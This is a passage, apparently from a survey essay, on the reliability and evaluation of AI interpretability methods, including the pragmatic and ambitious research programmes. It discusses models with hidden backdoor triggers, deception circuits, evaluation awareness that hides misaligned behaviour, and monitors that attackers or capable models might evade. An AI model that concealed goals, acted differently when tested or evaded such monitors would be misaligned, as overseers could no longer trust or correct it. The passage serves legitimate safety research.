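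| Disguising confidence scores | Membership, against attacks that use the scores | Membership, against attacks that use explanations |
| Limits on queries | The model, against attacks that need many queries | Attacks that need few queries or use many accounts |
| Access controls on stored reports | The person whose case the report explains | Reports that people share themselves |

*Differential privacy* adds random noise to limit how much any single record can affect the result. A parameter, ε, sets that limit, and smaller values are stricter. In one experiment in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020), private networks scored 80%, 62% and 51% with ε at 10, 2 and 0.5, compared with 84.3% for a network without privacy. At the strictest setting, the explanation spread importance over the input at random. The explanation may still have been accurate, since the network's predictions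 also seemed to be random.

Adding noise only to the explanations leaves the predictions unchanged. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025) found that a little noise in counterfactuals slightly reduced copying. More noise reduced it further but made the counterfactuals less realistic. An applicant may not be able to act on advice that describes an implausible person. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that someone who asks twice about the same decision will get two different explanations. Repeated requests also weaken the protection, because averaging 100 answers with independent noise cuts the random error to a tenth.

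Defences aimed at one kind of leak can reduce the usefulness of explanations much less. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the methods in *DeepLeak* (2026) reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. These methods may not also prevent copying. In another study, a simple perturbation of the explanations changed the accuracy of the copies by less than 0.7 percentage points.

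### Legal duties and levels of access

Milli and colleagues saw a conflict between explaining a model's decisions and keeping the model secret. The severity of this conflict depends on how much detail an explanation must contain, and most legal duties require little.

- In the United States, lenders must give specific principal reasons when they refuse credit. They usually list at most four.
- The EU's General Data Protection Regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in a recital, which isn't binding, and lawyers dispute what the binding articles require.
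- The EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to clear explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.
- A French law of 2016 requires public bodies to disclose, on request, the parameters of an algorithmic decision and, where appropriate, their weighting.

Only the French law comes close to requiring disclosure of a gradient. Disclosing the weights of a linear score reveals nearly the whole model, but a public body has less reason than a company to keep it secret.

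Different people can be given different levels of access. An applicant can receive the main reasons for a decision in words, while an auditor bound by confidentiality receives gradients or activations. The auditor's files and any reports already sent out need protection, because attackers can obtain explanations meant for someone else. This arrangement also gives the public less power to check the auditor. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale prefer audits that test inputs and outputs from outside. These audits expose less, but they can miss concealed behaviour, and finding such behaviour is the main reason to examine a model's internals.

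### Whether to publish interpretability research

The knowledge that lets developers steer a model, edit what it has learned or locate its safety mechanisms can also help other people weaken those mechanisms. Understanding networks better may also help companies build more powerful ones, perhaps faster than it helps make them safe.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed this second worry in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They concluded that no single rule fits all such work. They recommended publishing a result widely when it has little potential to improve capabilities, and otherwise sharing it first with a small group of trusted people.

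Some evidence suggests that the worry is realistic. *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, a paper from December 2022, used a task based on induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated phrases, to design a new language-model architecture. The 2023 paper that introduced the Mamba architecture used a similar task as a test. Goodfire's more recent work on hallucinations could make models more useful as well as more reliable. These cases show that capabilities research does draw on interpretability, but not how much sooner the advances came, since researchers had other tests of memory and might have reached the same designs without this one.

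Delay also has a drawback, because much of what people know about the weaknesses of interpretability tools comes from outsiders with open access. Heap and colleagues compared trained and random networks using the openly available Pythia models. Lek and colleagues could check Anthropic's natural language autoencoders because the company had released them for open models. Dombrowski and colleagues published a defence together with their attack. When a company reports an internal investigation of a closed model, outsiders can't repeat the work or repair the method.

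Publishing only part of the work can keep some of these benefits. A team can release its method and its results on a small open model while withholding the features it found in a deployed one. Others can then test the method, but they can't check the claims about the deployed model. Developers should be most careful when releasing weights and replacement models, because nobody can withdraw them afterward. Oksuz and colleagues cite evidence that a simplified model published as an explanation can leak more about its training data than the original does, so developers should test for such leaks before releasing one.

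## Building interpretability tools and understanding them

Suppose an auditor's tool indicates that a model contains a hidden mechanism, such as a trigger that makes it write insecure code. Whether the developer should act on this depends on how often the tool raises false alarms.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden mechanism, and a tool finds 90 of those 100. The table compares two false-alarm rates for the tool.

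| | Tool flags 20% of clean models | Tool flags 2% of clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Clean models flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 33% | 83% |
| Flawed models among those not flagged | 10 of 730 | 10 of 892 |

Two out of three alarms are false in one case, compared with one out of six in the other. Someone who has seen only the tool's successes can't tell which case applies, because the tool finds the same 90 models in both. Alarms are also less reliable when the mechanism is rarer. If only one model in 1,000 has it, about 4% of alarms are correct even at the lower false-alarm rate.

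Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many clean models. A tool that flags none of 30 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. Ruling out a rate above 2% with 95% confidence takes about 150 clean models and no false alarms. Flawed models can't be used to measure this rate, and nobody can certify that an ordinary language model is clean, so researchers would probably have to train matching models with and without a planted flaw.

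### Claims that an experiment could refute

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, was an early call for stricter evidence. They thought the field relied too much on intuition and striking pictures, and their main examples were saliency maps and studies of single neurons. They wanted researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. "This neuron detects dogs" becomes testable in this way if it comes with a prediction, such as that switching the neuron off will make the network worse at recognising dogs but not cats.

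Barez and colleagues still see similar problems in 2026. Papers often report carefully selected examples, leave out failures and omit simple baselines. Researchers also judge each kind of method by a different measure: sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error, circuits by how much of the behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how much they change the output, although all three can steer a model. The survey proposes five dimensions for testing any of these methods.

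| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the real effects of the parts? | Intervene on the parts and compare the effects with the scores |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Count the inputs on which changing the parts matters, and measure what a reconstruction leaves out |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Repeat the analysis with other random seeds, settings and paraphrased inputs |
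| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Switch the parts off, then everything else, and check other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Compare how well people predict or repair the model with and without it |

Most dimensions need more than one number. Suppose a method gives a component scores of 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts, and removing the component lowers the model's performance by 2, 4 and 6. The scores correlate perfectly with the effects but are half as large. A researcher can use the scores as they are to rank the prompts, but not to predict how much removing the component will lower performance.

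For causal validity, suppose a model scores 80 on a task, 20 with a circuit switched off, and 60 with everything except the circuit switched off. The survey's formulas give

necessity = 1 − 20/80 = 0.75 and sufficiency = 60/80 = 0.75.

If switching the circuit off also lowers the score on each of two control tasks by 20 points, the circuit's specificity is 60/(60 + 20 + 20) = 0.6.

These scores can be misleading. On a two-way choice, a model that falls from 90% to 50% has lost the ability entirely and is guessing, but the formula gives a necessity of only 1 − 50/90 = 0.44. If a model has two circuits that can each perform the task alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both score 0 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each result with the effect of ablating random parts of the same size. This would show whether any ablation of that size has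 a similar effect, but it wouldn't reveal a backup circuit.

Tests of human interpretability are the slowest and most expensive, which may help explain why so few papers on explainable AI include them. The survey also acknowledges that its metrics are not the only reasonable ones, that its pass marks are somewhat arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions may cost too much for large studies.

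Shared benchmarks spread some of this work across teams. MIB provides standard tasks for testing proposed circuits and the variables that researchers claim to find inside a model. SAEBench measures how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations and whether they help with tasks such as removing gender bias. RAVEL uses interchange interventions to test whether a method can locate the features for a given concept. Because every team runs the same tasks, nobody can choose only examples that suit their method. But a benchmark score mainly shows which method does better on those tasks. An auditor also needs to know how often the better method will be wrong about an unfamiliar model. Barez and colleagues warn that a method that excels at factual recall may do poorly on reasoning.

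*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that research groups in neuroscience reached different results on the same question even when they used the same data. The paper recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits equally well, instead of picking one. Researchers could still choose a list of candidate explanations that guarantees their favourite wins, but the paper asks them to disclose the list so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

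### Judging tools by what people can do with them

Pragmatists judge a tool by whether it helps solve a problem that matters. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Neel Nanda and his team, explains why they stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then find a *proxy task*, a measurable problem on today's models that tracks progress towards it. They try simple methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and design new ones only when these fail. They still welcome curiosity-driven work, but aim to limit it to about two weeks before looking for a proxy task to validate it.

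Google DeepMind's best evidence is its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which its researchers spent much of 2024 studying. They found designs with lower reconstruction error but didn't know what the improvement meant. Zero error would be excellent but seemed unrealistic, and they didn't know what an autoencoder with a small error could be used for. They learned much more from comparing autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks, and then put less effort into them. They still value autoencoders for discovery.

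Their main success story is Anthropic's use of steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. This raised the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests from 0% to about 8%. The steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

The result shows that 0% was not a safe estimate, but it doesn't establish that 8% is the right one. Google DeepMind says that a core difficulty is verifying that steering removed the model's awareness of a test and didn't just cause side effects. Steering in random directions with the same strength helps to check this. But nobody knows how the model would behave if it believed that no one was testing it, so there is no known correct answer to compare with the 8%.

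The team accepts that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic outlook but adds that practical benchmarks can also produce false discoveries, so they need the same random-network checks and uncertainty estimates.

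Others worry about how this standard affects research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods require extra resources and must compete with methods that don't look inside the model, so the work that survives is whatever outperforms the alternatives, whether or not it produces understanding. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic says that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that a rule requiring work to prove useful within ten years would have served them badly. Another participant replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. Both can be right, since a field can fund some of each, and the team describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

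### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself rather than his team. He compares behavioural tests to debugging a program with print statements. Each one gives a little information, but together they can still give a wrong picture of the program. Opening a debugger often shows that several assumptions were false.

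His second argument is that engineers have no idea when a safety method might stop working unless they know why it works, which would also help them tell which changes to a model would break it. Leo Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

He also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with the values its description predicts and see whether the model still performs as well. They can test a circuit by *causal scrubbing*, which swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the swaps should not change the behaviour. But every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests he can think of, so researchers use weaker ones. This discourages rigour, because a paper that applies a stricter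 test to an ordinary circuit looks no more impressive than earlier papers.

The progress Leo Gao cites is real but limited. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 performs the two-names task using more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has built sparse models that perform behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained those models to be legible, and Gao acknowledges that randomly picked neurons or connections are generally much harder to understand than the ones in the chosen circuits. He suggests building a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, and using the lessons from that to attempt the same with GPT-2.

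One reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* questions whether full understanding is possible. A model learns more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. If researchers settle for an answer that is merely more reliable, it is unclear how they differ from the pragmatists. Another reply defends the goal by arguing that using a simple detector gives models an incentive to hide whatever it detects, whereas explaining the cause of a problem might let engineers fix that cause.

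### Six research programmes

Barez and colleagues describe six orientations, including pragmatic and ambitious work. The others differ mainly in what they study or who does the explaining. The last column gives the survey's rating of how well each would work against a deceptive model.

| Orientation | Aim | Measure of success | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Useful safety measures without complete understanding | Results on proxy tasks | Medium |
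| Ambitious | A complete causal account of the model | Faithful explanations that people can use to simulate the model | High |
| Developmental | How abilities and mechanisms form in training | Whether measured changes in training match the formation of mechanisms | Unknown |
| Across time | Predicting and shaping behaviour through training | Accuracy of forecasts and effects of interventions | Unknown |
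| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Agreement between self-reports and internal mechanisms | Low |
| Automated | Analysis at a scale people can't manage | Coverage and faithfulness | Low |

The ratings are judgments, not test results. Ambitious work is rated "high" for what a complete account would offer, but no one has such an account yet, and most of the work's results so far come from small, controlled settings.

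Measuring error rates matters most for automated pipelines, because one mistake in the explaining model can recur across millions of descriptions. Barez and colleagues want these pipelines to report an estimated error rate with every finding. They suggest testing the pipelines on features whose explanations are already known and on features built to fool them. They also suggest that experts review a random sample, for instance 5%, without knowing which descriptions have already passed another check.

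For a million features, a 5% sample contains 50,000 descriptions. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 830 hours. The review would give a good estimate of the average error rate but would miss most rare errors. If 20 of the million descriptions made a dangerous feature sound harmless, the sample would contain about one of them.

### Short deadlines and doubts about the programme

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for developing interpretability quickly in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and writes that AI systems equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. On this view, an imperfect tool now may be more useful than a well-understood one that arrives too late.

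The deadline is a good reason to build tools before anyone fully understands them, but a weaker reason to delay measuring their errors, because nobody can say that a tool reliably detects most problems without knowing its detection rate. Frequent false alarms can also waste scarce time. In the example with 1,000 models, if each alarm takes a team a week to investigate, lowering the false-alarm rate from 20% to 2% saves 162 weeks of work without reducing the number of problems detected.

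Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the mechanistic programme will succeed at all. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large models are complex systems, like brains or the weather, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to simple interactions between parts. Any explanation of such a large model that was short enough for a person to follow would probably lose too much. They point to a series of methods that attracted attention and then disappointed, and prefer top-down work on patterns spread across many neurons. A long-standing sceptic who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called the retreat from ambitious work "entirely foreseeable".

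Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, replies to several kinds of sceptic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He lists cases where interpretability improved AI systems. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of *register tokens* later improved vision transformers. These cases show that interpretability has produced something useful, but not that its tools can certify a model as safe. An engineer can get a good idea from an unreliable explanation and then confirm it by measuring the new model's performance.

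Nanda takes a position between the two. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he sees no realistic path to the robust guarantees that some people want. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarises his position as the hope that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help people muddle through, if other techniques fill the gaps. That is about 81% overall. How reassuring that is depends on what gets missed, and a goal that a model is concealing would probably be among the hardest things to read.

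Most of these texts are position papers. They show what experienced researchers believe and often why, but counting their opinions would not settle who is right. Google DeepMind's change of direction is slightly stronger evidence because the team was giving up on its own work. But the change partly reflects the team's goals, which include producing useful results within about ten years.

### Where practical success is not enough

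Pragmatists and ambitious researchers argue mostly about understanding models. Understanding a tool is a separate and often easier task. A researcher can know exactly what a linear probe calculates while knowing little about the network it is applied to. Still, a good record on practical tasks can substitute for knowing how a tool fails only if the tests resemble the cases where people will use it.

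The first difficulty is that tests can miss rare failures. A monitor that makes no mistakes on 1,000 test conversations could still fail on up to 0.3% of real ones, which would be 3,000 failures a day in a service that handles a million conversations daily. More tests reduce this uncertainty only if they include the kinds of conversation that cause trouble, and an attacker will look for kinds that the tests left out.

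A tool that works well in tests can also fail when conditions change. Suppose a detector scores every word in a text and takes the average. A dangerous sentence of 20 words makes up a fifth of a 100-word message, but only 0.2% of a 10,000-word document, so it barely affects the document's score. Someone who knows how the detector works can predict this failure in advance, but someone who knows only its excellent record on short messages can't. Similarly, Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector that reduces toxic language on a standard benchmark may not work on new slang or in other languages. They also expect that capable models may learn to represent information in ways that resist published tools, in which case even a carefully measured error rate would no longer be accurate.

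Claims that something is absent are the hardest to support. Barez and colleagues describe a team that finds no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a model's computation. If 100 of 1,000 models have such a circuit, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, and the team recognises any circuit in the part it examines, the team would find 30 and miss 70. Finding no circuit would therefore lower the chance that a model has one only from 10% to about 7% (70 of the remaining 970 models). Nobody can yet measure what share of a model's computation an analysis covers, so in practice even this small reduction would be hard to calculate.

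A team can make a similar mistake with features. It might examine the 1,000 features whose descriptions seem most relevant to harmful behaviour and find no problem, but miss a feature with a harmless description that contributes to deception. According to the survey, the model's self-reports are also insufficient to establish that a hidden objective is absent. The survey recommends that reports state what the team examined and with which tools. For example, another team can check the claim that "no deception circuit was found among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores", and the wording makes clear that the remaining 90% could still contain one.
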